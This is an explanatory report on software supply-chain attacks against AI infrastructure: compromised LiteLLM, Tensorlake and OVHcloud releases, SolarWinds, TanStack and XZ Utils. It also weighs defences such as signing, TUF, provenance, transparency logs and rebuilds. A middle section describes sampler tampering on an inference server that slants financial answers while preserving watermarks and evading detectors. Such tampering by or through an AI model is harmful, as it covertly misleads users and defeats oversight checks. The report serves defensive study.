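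The contributor worked on documentation but had permission to change the tool's releases. According to Clubic's *OVHcloud : un pirate a glissé un logiciel espion*, replacing the files took 25 minutes. The attacker then rewrote the list of hashes published beside them, so a user who compared a download with the list would have found a match. OVHcloud's installation script didn't check hashes.

One customer's automated build checked a file against a stored copy of its original hash. The build began to fail as soon as the attacker replaced the file, and the customer told OVHcloud. The check worked because the attacker couldn't reach the stored hash. Customers who compiled the tool themselves or used OVHcloud's container were also safe.

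Command-line tools like this one matter to AI deployments because infrastructure staff use them. If Norbury rented its machines from OVHcloud, these staff would be the people most likely to install the tool, and their laptops hold the keys to those machines. If a compromised vendor binary installed malware that stole the keys, one or more operators would be compromised too. OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, told affected users to change every secret on their disks.

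Someone had controlled the contributor's account since at least March 5, more than seven months before the swap. Analysts at OpenSourceMalware, a threat-intelligence platform, linked that earlier break-in to GlassWorm, a group that targets software developers. They inferred, but could not prove, that the same people replaced the files in October.

### Installation and the first two hours

Some malicious packages run as soon as a developer installs them, even if the developer never uses them. Tensorlake provides sandboxes, which are isolated environments where customers run AI agents and AI-written code. On October 8, 2026, researchers found malware in version 0.5.144 of its development kit on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) points out that the sandboxes gave no protection, because the malware ran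 on the developer's own machine as soon as installation began.

The malware belonged to a family of worms called Shai-Hulud. It searched for publishing credentials and could use them to release infected versions of the victim's own packages. It might also wipe the victim's personal files if they cancelled a stolen GitHub token while the malware was still running. Victims therefore had to remove the malware before cancelling the token, although the usual advice after a theft is to cancel credentials immediately. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) links the release to earlier attacks that used stolen publishing credentials, which suggests that the attacker entered at the distribution stage.

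The four incidents lasted for different lengths of time, and a different kind of outsider raised the alarm in most of them.

| Malicious release | Entry point | Exposure | First known warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 24 | Dependency, then distribution | 2 h 32 min on PyPI | A user whose computer froze |
| Tensorlake 0.5.144, October 8 | Probably distribution | About 11 min until detection | Security researchers |
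| OVHcloud tool, five versions, October 19 | Distribution | 1 h 34 min | A customer with a stored hash |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 21 | Build | 1 h 44 min on PyPI; 2 h 34 min for containers | A researcher at the security firm Upwind |

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the packages were available in March. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI counts more than two and a half hours from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, since PyPI carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM's own advice also covers anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours that day.

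Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, noticed the malware in March partly by luck. He investigated the LiteLLM package because his computer had run out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new copy of Python, which started the malware again, and so on. The attackers hadn't intended this. A more careful version would have used hardly any memory, and McMahon might not have noticed it.

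Reporting a malicious package quickly doesn't immediately end the danger. In October the Upwind researcher reported the attack 27 minutes after the package appeared, but PyPI took another 77 minutes to quarantine it. In March the first report came after 79 minutes, and the quarantine followed 72 minutes later.

Popular packages can spread a lot of malware in this time. Users and automated systems downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in March, at about 780 downloads a minute. LiteLLM normally had about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of them took whatever version was newest. Tensorlake's kit averages about 12,000 downloads a week, which is only about 13 in 11 minutes, but a worm needs just one victim with the right credentials to reach a more popular package.

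PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that stops a computer from installing any release younger than, say, three days. If Norbury had used one, its machines would not have installed any of the three malicious LiteLLM versions. However, the setting delays urgent security fixes unless staff make an exception for them. It might not have helped with OVHcloud's tool, since the attacker put new files under version numbers that were months old. A cooldown also relies on somebody else installing the release and discovering the problem first.

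### What a gateway sees

A company's AI gateway, such as LiteLLM, is an unusually good place for a malicious program to look for credentials, because it needs a valid key for every AI provider the company uses. All the prompts and answers also pass through it. An attacker who alters the gateway can obtain all of this without breaking into any of the providers.

The October malware took advantage of this position. It ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM, and gathered cloud credentials, browser data and the login files of AI programming tools. It also tried to extract the gateway's saved credentials and model settings, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026). A second component checked a web page every hour for the address of a server, then would fetch and run new code from that server.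 This would have let the attacker do more than steal data, such as change prompts as they passed through the gateway.

An ordinary bug in LiteLLM suggests how visible such changes might be. From July 4 to July 10, 2026, two versions of the gateway moved the system instructions in certain requests from Claude Code to a different place. The answers remained correct, but the provider could no longer reuse its earlier work on the conversation. Customers noticed because their daily costs doubled or tripled. Someone who altered the instructions deliberately could avoid raising costs, and customers could then detect the change only from the answers.

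### Tampering at the sampling step

An inference server can change a model's answers without changing the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The sampler is part of the server's software, so at Norbury it comes from Tarn.

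Suppose the model is completing the sentence "The company's financial outlook is" and gives "stable" a probability of 50%, "negative" 30% and "positive" 20%. A tampered sampler could double the figure for "positive" to 40. The three figures would then total 120, so the chance of "positive" would rise from 20% to 40/120, or about 33%. The sampler would still choose only words to which the model gave a substantial probability. The weights file would be unchanged, so its hash would still match.

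Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory*, tested this kind of attack on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They gave the model 50 prompts about credit assessments and 50 about investments, and counted words favourable to the company or investment. They also added a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets a detector recognise AI-written text. Some financial regulators and companies treat an intact watermark as evidence that nobody has interfered with an answer.

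A version of the attack designed to preserve the watermark raised the share of favourable words from 1.2% to 2.2% on the credit prompts and from 1.3% to 2.5% on the investment prompts. These shares are 1.8 and 1.9 times those in watermarked text from an untampered sampler, and about 1.7 and 1.6 times those in text with no watermark. The watermark signal became slightly stronger, so a check for it would have missed the tampering. A cruder version roughly tripled the favourable words but destroyed the watermark.

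In another comparison, none of six automated detectors flagged the tampered output. Five flagged text in which the attacker had edited words after generation, and two flagged text from a model given hidden instructions in its prompt. The attack also worked on two other models and with two other kinds of watermark, but those tests used only three prompts each.

More favourable words don't necessarily mean a better credit rating. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured vocabulary rather than the final judgement, and that they did not test commercial-sized models. The experiments show that someone who controls the sampler can slant a text without triggering the usual alarms, but it is still unknown how much this would change anyone's decisions.

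The paper's theoretical argument that such tampering is hard to detect is weaker than its experiments. It relies on a formula for the smallest number of random draws, N, that an auditor would need to tell the tampered sampler from an honest one:

N ≥ ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the error rate the auditor accepts, and D measures how far the tampered probabilities are from the honest ones. The minimum number of draws grows without limit as D approaches zero. But the paper counts tampering as hard to detect whenever D is below 0.5, which at a 5% error rate guarantees only that the auditor needs at least six draws. Even when D is 0.001, the minimum is about 3,000 draws, which a busy service produces within seconds.

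The greater difficulty is that an auditor who sees only the text doesn't know what the honest probabilities were. Norbury has the weights, so it could recalculate the probabilities for a sample of past answers on a separate, trusted server and check whether the chosen words fit, but its customers could not. An attacker could also limit the tampering to a few companies or topics, and Norbury would then have to sample the affected conversations to detect it.

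Yao and colleagues tested two defences against a stronger version of the attack, in which 55% of the words were ones the attacker favoured. Better random numbers from the operating system lowered the rate only to 52%, because the tampered sampler still controlled how they were used. A quantum random number generator combined with hardware that runs only approved code lowered it to 24%, about what the researchers expected without an attack. The generator alone reduced the rate by only about 35%. The researchers report no test of the hardware with ordinary random numbers, so it isn't clear that the quantum generator is necessary. If the hardware prevents an altered sampler from running, the source of the random numbers should matter much less.

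## What a valid signature proves

Norbury's first defence against a tampered inference server is to check Tarn's signature before installing it. A small example with RSA, a widely used signature scheme, makes clear what the check establishes. Suppose Tarn's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. (Real keys and hashes are enormous, and real schemes add some further steps.)

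1. Tarn's computer calculates the hash of the new server. Suppose it is 5.
2. The computer raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. 5⁷ is 78,125, which leaves 14, so the signature is 14.
3. Tarn sends Norbury the file and the signature.
4. Norbury's computer calculates the hash of the file it received.
5. It raises the signature to the power of 3, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5. If the hash from step 4 is also 5, the signature is valid.

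If someone altered the file in transit and its hash became 6, step 5 would still give 5, and the check would fail. With such small numbers, anyone can easily factor 33 into 3 × 11 and find the private key, but a typical real key uses a number with more than 600 digits.

A valid signature therefore shows that someone able to use Tarn's private key signed exactly these bytes. To conclude that the file is safe to run, Norbury has to add six premises:

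1. Only Tarn can use the private key.
2. Tarn meant to release this file.
3. The file matches the source code that Tarn's engineers reviewed.
4. That source code is harmless.
5. The signature covers everything that affects how the program behaves.
6. The version is current, and Tarn has not withdrawn it.

The file would pass the check even if all six were false. Checking is still worthwhile because it catches changes made by people who can't use the key. For example, the attacker who swapped OVHcloud's files could not have produced a valid signature if the hijacked account had had no access to the key.

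### SolarWinds and the backdoor it signed

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Intruders first got into the company's development environment on September 4, 2019, according to SolarWinds' account, which Krebs on Security (2021) summarised. They first tested whether they could add code unnoticed. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* describes signs of such tests from October 2019, in which the intruders added code that did nothing.

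The attackers then installed a program on the machine that built Orion. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that the program waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original when the build ended. The program also had several safeguards against build errors, which would have led developers to investigate. A developer who read the source code before or after the build would not have found the backdoor.

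SolarWinds' pipeline signed the backdoored file as usual. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the signature came from the company's genuine code-signing certificate, the document that ties its name to its public key. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature to March 24, 2020. SolarWinds' own website hosted several such updates, signed between March and May. FireEye exposed the attack on December 13, 264 days after the March 24 signature.

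The attackers did not need to steal the signing key, because SolarWinds signed the updates itself and meant to release them. Its customers wrongly assumed that the binary matched the source code. Build provenance, a signed record of how a vendor made a binary, addresses this assumption.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the vendor intended the release. LiteLLM's pipeline signed version 1.107.0, which the company never meant to release. Even a binary that the vendor built faithfully and released on purpose can be harmful if its source code is harmful. This can happen when an attacker earns a maintainer's trust, as in the XZ Utils case.

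### Who can use the key

Special hardware can prevent the theft of a private key without preventing its misuse. In 2008 an attacker broke into a system that the Linux company Red Hat used to sign software. Red Hat believed the key was safe because extracting it required physical access to custom hardware, but the attacker got the system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. A computer that checks a signature can't detect whether an attacker had the key or only had access to the signing system. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) recounts the Red Hat case and treats the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to holding the key.

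OpenAI replaced signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026, although it had found no evidence that anyone had misused them. The first replacement followed an attack on Axios, a JavaScript web-request library with over 100 million weekly downloads. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that in late March attackers took over a lead maintainer's npm account and published malicious versions of the library. Security experts attributed the attack to North Korean hackers.

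On March 31, an automated job that OpenAI used in signing its macOS apps downloaded and ran one of these versions. The job had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the programming tool Codex and the browser Atlas. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mistake. The job requested a component by a movable tag instead of a fixed hash, and it set no minimum age for new packages.

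OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably failed to steal the certificate, partly because of when each step of the job ran. It treated the certificate as compromised anyway. It also checked its published software for unauthorised changes and found none.

OpenAI announced the second replacement on May 13, five days after the date it had set for revoking the old macOS certificate. The attack on TanStack had reached two employees' computers, and the attackers had stolen some credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories held signing certificates, so OpenAI re-signed its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had started to introduce a minimum package age and other controls, but the two computers had not yet received the new settings, which would have blocked the malicious package.

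OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) again reports no altered releases and no malware signed with its certificates. It doesn't specify whether the stolen credentials included the signing keys.

The evidence is fairly good for macOS apps. Apple checks most apps in a step called notarisation before macOS will open them without a warning, and OpenAI reviewed every notarisation made with the old certificates. But someone with a copied key could sign files on their own computer and skip notarisation. OpenAI would probably learn of such a file only if somebody found it.

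Nobody has shown that an outsider used OpenAI's keys. But for several weeks the company was not sure enough of the keys to rely on them, and a user who checked a signature during that time would still have seen a valid result.

### Files outside the signature

In October 2026 the security firm Check Point described fake ChatGPT and Claude apps that attackers had put on GitHub. The downloads contained genuine programs signed by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide Malware Behind Signed ChatGPT and Claude Binaries*. The attackers had placed a malicious library (a file of extra code) next to each program, which loaded it at startup. The signatures were valid but didn't cover the library. The malware mined cryptocurrency in the cases Check Point observed, though it could have installed something worse.

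A downloaded AI model comes with other files, such as code that assembles the prompt and formats the answer, and settings that this code reads. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests what an attacker can do by changing only these files. The researchers altered the code and a settings file so that together they changed the final answer, for example by adding a banner or a disclaimer. The change took effect only if the two files matched, which made it hard to spot by inspecting either one alone.

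On five recent models, the manipulation succeeded in 91–100% of cases without a defence and in 75–82% when signatures covered only the weights, containers or packages. The signatures probably had little to do with the decrease, since the signed files were unaltered and therefore passed the check. Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100% to the way each test formatted, read or filtered the output.

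Ordinary testing might not have revealed the change either. Accuracy on six standard benchmarks moved by less than two percentage points, because the model still gave nearly the same answers apart from the added text. The experiments used harmless additions, so they don't establish how well a more damaging change would stay hidden.

A signature over the whole bundle, including the code and settings, blocks this attack, because any edit makes the signature invalid. It would protect Norbury from a stranger who uploads an altered copy of a reputable model, but not from someone who can also sign the altered bundle.

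Signing everything is harder when some files change often. Norbury's product staff may edit the system prompt several times a week, and each edit would need a new signature. If the prompt is left unsigned, someone can change it, as happened to Grok's prompt in May 2025, and the signatures on the model and server will remain valid.

### Revocation and its delays

A vendor that no longer trusts a certificate can have it revoked. The authority that issued the certificate adds it to a public list, and computers that consult the list then reject its signatures. Revocation affects every file signed with the certificate, including harmless files, so vendors often delay it.

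SolarWinds had signed the backdoored Orion updates with the same certificate as many products with no known problem. It had to rebuild and re-sign those products before it could revoke the certificate without disrupting its customers. N-able's *Digital Certificate Update for MSP Products* (2020), a notice about SolarWinds' products for IT service companies, first gave the revocation date as December 21, 2020. The date moved to December 23, then to February 22 and then to March 8, 2021.

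The signature on the backdoored file remained valid for 349 days, until the certificate was revoked, including 85 days after FireEye exposed the attack. SolarWinds (2021) told customers that after the revocation their operating systems would refuse new installations, but that those who already had the software might notice no immediate effect.

OpenAI set its revocation dates about four weeks after each announcement. Immediate revocation could have made macOS block genuine apps that users were downloading or opening for the first time. In the meantime OpenAI worked with Apple to prevent new notarisations with the old certificates. A fake app signed with a stolen key would then lack notarisation, and macOS would block it unless the user overrode the warning.

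Some users still had trouble. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user reported finding the Codex app in the bin and suspected a feud between Apple and OpenAI. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's statement about Axios.

### Old versions and The Update Framework

An attacker can also exploit a genuine release that nobody has revoked. Suppose version 8 of Tarn's server fixes a serious flaw in version 7. Version 7 still has a valid signature, so in a rollback attack, an attacker who controls the download site offers it to Norbury as an update and then uses the flaw to break in. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending Norbury the same old list of releases, so Norbury never finds out about version 8. An attacker may be able to withhold news of a revoked key in the same way.

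The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification for update systems that resist these attacks. It grew out of research on Linux package managers and an updater for the anonymity network Tor. Its designers expected that attackers would sometimes obtain a vendor's keys, so they divided the signing among four roles, each with its own keys and its own file to sign.

| Role | What its file contains | What an attacker with only this role's keys could do |
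|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that count for every role | Install anything, by appointing new keys |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved release | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot file | Hide new releases until another file expires |

According to Samuel and colleagues, an attacker without the root keys needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys to install malicious software. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal, because an automated server uses it frequently. The specification recommends keeping the root, targets and snapshot keys offline, but Samuel and colleagues expected some vendors to automate the snapshot role too. For those vendors, the targets keys would be the attacker's main obstacle.

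When Norbury's computer looks for an update, it starts with a root file that came with the updater. It downloads any newer root files one at a time, and accepts each only if it has enough valid signatures from both the previous file's keys and its own. It then reads the timestamp, snapshot and targets files. For each, it checks the signatures, rejects a version number lower than the one it last accepted, and stops if the expiry date has passed. Finally, it downloads the program and compares its hash with the one in the targets file.

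The version numbers prevent rollback, and the expiry dates limit how long a freeze can last. If each timestamp file lasts one day, an attacker without the timestamp key can hide version 8 for at most a day before Norbury's updater reports a problem. Expiry also gives some protection to a customer who never hears about a revocation, because trust in a signature ends unless the vendor renews it.

A role can also require several signatures. Suppose Tarn has three root keys and any two of them must sign. If, for illustration, a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining each key in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance of obtaining at least two is:

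3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With a single key it would be 1%. The benefit largely disappears if all three keys are on the same machine.

Separate root keys also make it safer to replace a stolen key. In August 2008 an attacker broke into the server that signed packages for Fedora, another version of Linux. Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old key, which the attacker might have had. A TUF client would instead accept new signing keys only if they were signed with the root keys.

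In the post *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, Sigstore, a project that provides tools for signing open-source software, describes the regular renewals that the expiry dates require as by far the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a narrow threat. The renewals also give the vendor more work, and if Tarn forgot one, its honest customers would stop receiving updates.

TUF would not have prevented the SolarWinds attack. Samuel and colleagues assume that the vendor's internal processes are secure, so a TUF client would have accepted the backdoored update as a normal release. But TUF could have helped with recovery. SolarWinds could have signed a new targets file without the bad releases, and customers' updaters would have stopped installing them. Its other products could have kept their signatures. Customers who had already installed the backdoor would still have had to remove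 it themselves.

### Lists of approved programs

Once programs arrive, Norbury can also control which ones its machines run. Under binary allowlisting, a computer runs only the programs that staff have approved. NCSC New Zealand's *Application control*, guidance from a government cybersecurity agency, lists this type of control among the most effective protections against malware and ransomware. Allowlisting works well against an unknown program that an employee downloads by mistake.

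A compromised vendor binary is different because it arrives as a new version of a program that staff have already approved. Whether it runs depends on how the list identifies programs. *Guide to mastering app control*, from the security company Red Canary, compares the usual methods. The last column of the table shows how each method would handle a tampered update.

| Rule based on | Main drawback | What happens to a tampered, signed update |
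|---|---|---|
| Hash | Staff must approve every new version | Blocked until staff approve its hash |
| Publisher's signature | It relies on the vendor's signing | It runs |
| Location on the disk | Users may be able to put files there | It runs if installed in the usual place |

A publisher rule would have allowed the backdoored Orion file. A hash rule would have blocked it only until staff approved the update, and they would normally have taken the new hash from the file SolarWinds supplied. Hash rules are more useful when someone changes a file after approval, as happened with OVHcloud's tool.

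Publisher rules can also be broader than staff realise. OpenAI tells business customers that its Team ID, which identifies it as an Apple developer, did not change when it replaced its certificate. Companies whose rules use the Team ID may not need to update them. But a rule that checks only the Team ID would also accept a file signed with the old certificate. A rule that specifies the new certificate's fingerprint (its hash) would reject that file.

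The Australian government's security manual ties publisher rules to particular products to narrow what they allow. Such a rule would block a malicious program signed with a stolen vendor certificate, unless the program matched an approved product. *Why the Information Security Manual (ISM) Control ‘1471’ Isn't Practical for Allowlisting*, by the allowlisting software vendor Airlock Digital, accepts this aim but argues that the method is impractical on a large scale. Product-specific rules also would not have blocked SolarWinds' compromised update, because the attackers had altered an approved product.

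Anthropic uses binary allowlisting and monitoring software on employees' devices, which it says together block "less sophisticated malware". It lists attacks through suppliers as a separate danger, and its measures against them include checking packages and verifying signatures in its build pipeline.

Allowlisting has a further weakness in AI deployments, where much of the software is written in Python. The approved program is often Python itself, which reads packages such as LiteLLM from separate files. Unless the allowlist also covers those files, approving Python effectively approves every package on the machine. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 ran whenever Python started, so an allowlist that covered only the main program would not have blocked it.

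## Checking how a binary was built

SolarWinds' customers could not tell from a signature whether Orion matched its source code. A vendor can supply evidence of a match by publishing provenance for each release, and outsiders can check this by building the same program themselves and comparing the results. A public log of releases addresses a different threat, in which an attacker sends a tampered binary to a single customer.

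### What a provenance record contains

SLSA (short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, and pronounced "salsa") is a public specification for provenance records. It recommends a format from in-toto, a more general framework for signed statements about the steps in making software. For version 8 of Tarn's inference server, the record might contain the following:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
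| Subject | The name and hash of the finished binary |
| Build type | The procedure that the build followed |
| External parameters | Tarn's instructions for this build, such as which repository and branch to use |
| Resolved dependencies | The exact state of the source code, and the packages and tools that the build downloaded |
| Builder | The service that ran the build |
| Metadata | The build's number and its start and finish times |

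A branch called "main" changes whenever someone adds code, so the record should also give a hash that identifies the exact code the build service fetched. SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted because whoever starts a build can choose them, and it requires the receiver to check them.

The list of dependencies may be incomplete, since even the highest level requires only a best effort. SLSA also rates each program separately from its dependencies, so Tarn's server could reach the top level while containing a library with no provenance.

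### Build levels and the receiver's check

SLSA grades builds from 0 to 3.

| Level | What it requires | What a forger would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of the build, which may be unsigned | Write a false record |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the build, and creates and signs the record | Interfere with the build or the record, which may be easy |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Exploit a serious flaw in the service |

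Level 3 still assumes an honest build service. It doesn't cover a malicious administrator there, so Norbury has to decide which services to trust before it can check any records. The check itself has three steps:

1. Norbury's computer verifies the signature on the record and looks up the build service in Norbury's list of trusted services.
2. It calculates the binary's hash and compares it with the one in the record.
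3. It compares the repository, build type and parameters with the values Norbury expects, and rejects any parameter it doesn't recognise.

Without step 3, the computer would accept a program that an attacker built from their own code on the same service. Norbury can get the expected values from Tarn, or compare each release with the previous one and investigate any change. The sample command in the Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* checks only which organisation owns the code, so on its own it would accept a file from any of that organisation's projects.

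Two of the attacks described earlier would have been stopped if users' software had rejected any file without a matching record from the right build service. The attackers who uploaded malicious LiteLLM packages in March 2026 bypassed the company's build process, and the person who replaced OVHcloud's files did not alter its pipeline, so neither had such a record for the malicious files.

The October attack on LiteLLM is harder to judge because the attacker ran the company's real pipeline on code from a lookalike repository. A record that named the lookalike would have failed step 3. But if the record named only the pipeline's own repository, and the code arrived as an unlisted dependency, it would have passed.

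Provenance might not have helped SolarWinds' customers. The attackers controlled the build machine and restored the original source file after the build, so a record written by that machine would have listed the genuine source. According to SLSA, its higher levels make it harder for attackers to forge records and to keep their access to a build platform. A fresh environment for every build would have removed the attackers' program, unless they had also broken into the system that creates the environments.

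### Sigstore's short-lived keys

The service that signs these records needs a key, and a key that lasts for years gives thieves years to steal it. Sigstore ties each signature to an account instead. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process:

1. The signing tool creates a new key pair.
2. It obtains a token from an identity provider such as GitHub or Google. The token identifies a person's account or, for an automated build, the pipeline.
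3. It sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate service, Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the key to the identity.
4. The tool signs the file and discards the private key.
5. It adds the file's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public log.

Norbury's computer later checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and confirms that the identity matches the expected one. The certificate will have expired by then, but the recorded time shows whether it was valid when the tool used it. Someone who steals a developer's laptop a month later won't find a signing key to copy.

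This arrangement shifts the risk from keys to accounts and to Sigstore itself. Sigstore's *Threat Model* sets out the consequences of different break-ins:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| One account | Sign anything that account is trusted to sign |
| An identity provider | Sign as any account at that provider |
| Fulcio | Sign as anyone |
| Rekor | Make late signatures look timely, or deny that valid ones exist |
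| Sigstore's root keys | Replace all of these services |

Sigstore protects its root with five offline keys, three of which must sign any change, but it leaves account security to the accounts' owners and providers. A valid Sigstore signature therefore shows that someone logged in as Tarn's pipeline at a certain time, but not that they were authorized to do so.

### A special binary for one victim

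Suppose an attacker who can use Tarn's signing process makes a tampered version 8 and sends it only to Norbury. The signature is valid, and no other customer receives the file, so nobody is likely to notice. Norbury can protect itself by refusing any release that isn't in a public transparency log. The attacker then has to add the tampered file's hash to the log, where Tarn can see two hashes for version 8 although it released only one.

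The log must make it impossible to remove an entry without detection. Most logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single root hash that changes if any entry changes. For a log with eight entries, the server hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the server sends Norbury the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. Norbury's computer combines these with the hash of entry 3 and checks that the result equals the root. The proof takes three hashes in a log of eight entries, because 2³ = 8, and only 30 in a log of a billion.

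A dishonest log operator could still show Norbury one tree and everyone else another. Independent observers, called witnesses, guard against this by comparing the roots that different users receive. Sigstore promised in *Rekor v2 GA*, its announcement of a redesigned log, to build witnessing into Rekor "soon", so the feature was not ready at launch.

Google uses a log in this way for its Android software. According to Google's *Android Security*, if a Google-signed app released after May 1, 2026 is missing from the public ledger, Google did not intend to release it. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* reports that Google calls a signature a certificate of origin and a ledger entry a certificate of intent. The second phrase slightly overstates what an entry proves, since an insider who can add entries can make an unauthorised release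 look intended, although the entry would be publicly visible.

Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that a log loses much of its value if nobody monitors it, and describes work on a tool that alerts developers when an entry uses their identity. Such an alert could have helped LiteLLM in October 2026. The attacker deleted the records of the release runs, but could not have deleted an entry in a public log.

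An alert is useful only if the vendor can tell that something is wrong with the release. Log entries for the backdoored Orion updates would have looked normal to SolarWinds.

### Building the program again

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. Many builds aren't, for trivial reasons. If the compiler writes the time into the program, a build at 14:02 and another at 14:03 will have different hashes. Developers can fix this by using a fixed date, sorting files into a consistent order and specifying the exact version of every tool.

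Independent parties can then compile the published source and compare hashes. This would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor if someone had done it on a machine the attackers didn't control. That machine would have compiled the original source file instead of the attackers' replacement, and the hashes would have differed. A mismatch doesn't show which binary is bad, but it gives investigators a reason to look.

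The builders must be independent. SLSA gives the example of several rebuilders who all run the same pipeline software. An attacker who finds one flaw in that software can compromise all of them, and their hashes will still match.

Closed source is a bigger obstacle for Norbury. Like Orion, Tarn's server is a commercial product that outsiders can't compile without the vendor's permission. Tarn could give its code to several outside builders or set up separate build systems of its own. SLSA calls the first option unacceptable in many cases and the second "likely prohibitively expensive". Norbury might still reasonably ask Tarn for at least one more build by a separate team, because the server handles a whole model unencrypted.

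### TanStack's valid provenance

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). They did not steal a password or change the release pipeline's instructions. The project's own account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, describes how they got in:

1. An outsider proposed a change to the code. An automated test ran the proposed code without waiting for a maintainer's approval.
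2. That code put malicious files into a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project's pipelines share. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change. This started the release pipeline, which loaded the malicious files from the cache.
4. The malware took the pipeline's short-lived identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages to npm.

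TanStack summed up the attack by saying that "our own CI pipeline stole its own publish token" for the attacker (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). (CI, or continuous integration, is automated building and testing.) Malicious releases also appeared under the names of Mistral AI and of Guardrails AI, whose software Norbury might use as a safety filter. The attack also led OpenAI to replace its signing certificates a second time.

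The malicious packages carried valid provenance. The SLSA project confirmed in its own analysis (May 2026) that the signatures were genuine and that the records correctly listed the build service, the TanStack repository and the release workflow. A customer who followed all three steps of the check would have accepted the packages.

npm's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA Level 2, so several reports were wrong to say that the packages had reached Level 3. Level 2 allows builds to influence one another, while Level 3 forbids a build from planting false entries in another build's cache or reaching the keys that sign provenance. According to SLSA's analysis, a build service that met these Level 3 requirements would have prevented the attack.

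That conclusion is fair, but a build labeled Level 3 might still have been compromised. The Eclipse Foundation advises projects to reach Level 3 on GitHub by moving the build into a separate, reusable workflow. If that workflow had loaded the same shared cache, it would presumably have loaded the malware too. GitHub has since blocked the direct route the attackers used to write to the cache, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* (2026), although some privately hosted versions of GitHub may lack the restriction.

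A different kind of check could have raised the alarm within minutes. Both release runs failed their tests and skipped the official publishing step, yet packages appeared on npm during those runs. TanStack had no automatic alert for this mismatch, and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first package appeared. It acknowledged it had been lucky, because malware that didn't break the tests could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

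An independent rebuild doesn't depend on that sort of luck. A rebuilder with its own clean cache would have produced packages without the malware, and their hashes would not have matched the ones on npm.

### The altered archive of XZ Utils

The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor had become a maintainer and could publish releases. Linux distributions usually built XZ Utils from a release archive, a compressed bundle of source files that the maintainer prepared, instead of from the public repository. In early 2024 the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained an altered build script that wasn't in the repository. During the build, the script extracted hidden code from two files that looked like test data and added it to the XZ library. On some systems this gave the attacker a way in through the remote-login program.

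Rebuilding from the archive would not have revealed the backdoor, because two honest builders using the same archive, tools and settings would both have produced the backdoored library, with matching hashes. The script also inserted the backdoor only when it detected that a Debian or Red Hat style package was being built for a common type of processor. A researcher who compiled the library differently could have got a clean copy and assumed that its difference from the packaged version was harmless.

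SLSA's definitions fit this case better than everyday usage. Under SLSA, a bundle of source files is a package, because somebody made it from something else, and needs its own provenance. If the distributions had accepted only archives that a hosted service made from the public repository, the attacker could not have added a script from a private computer.

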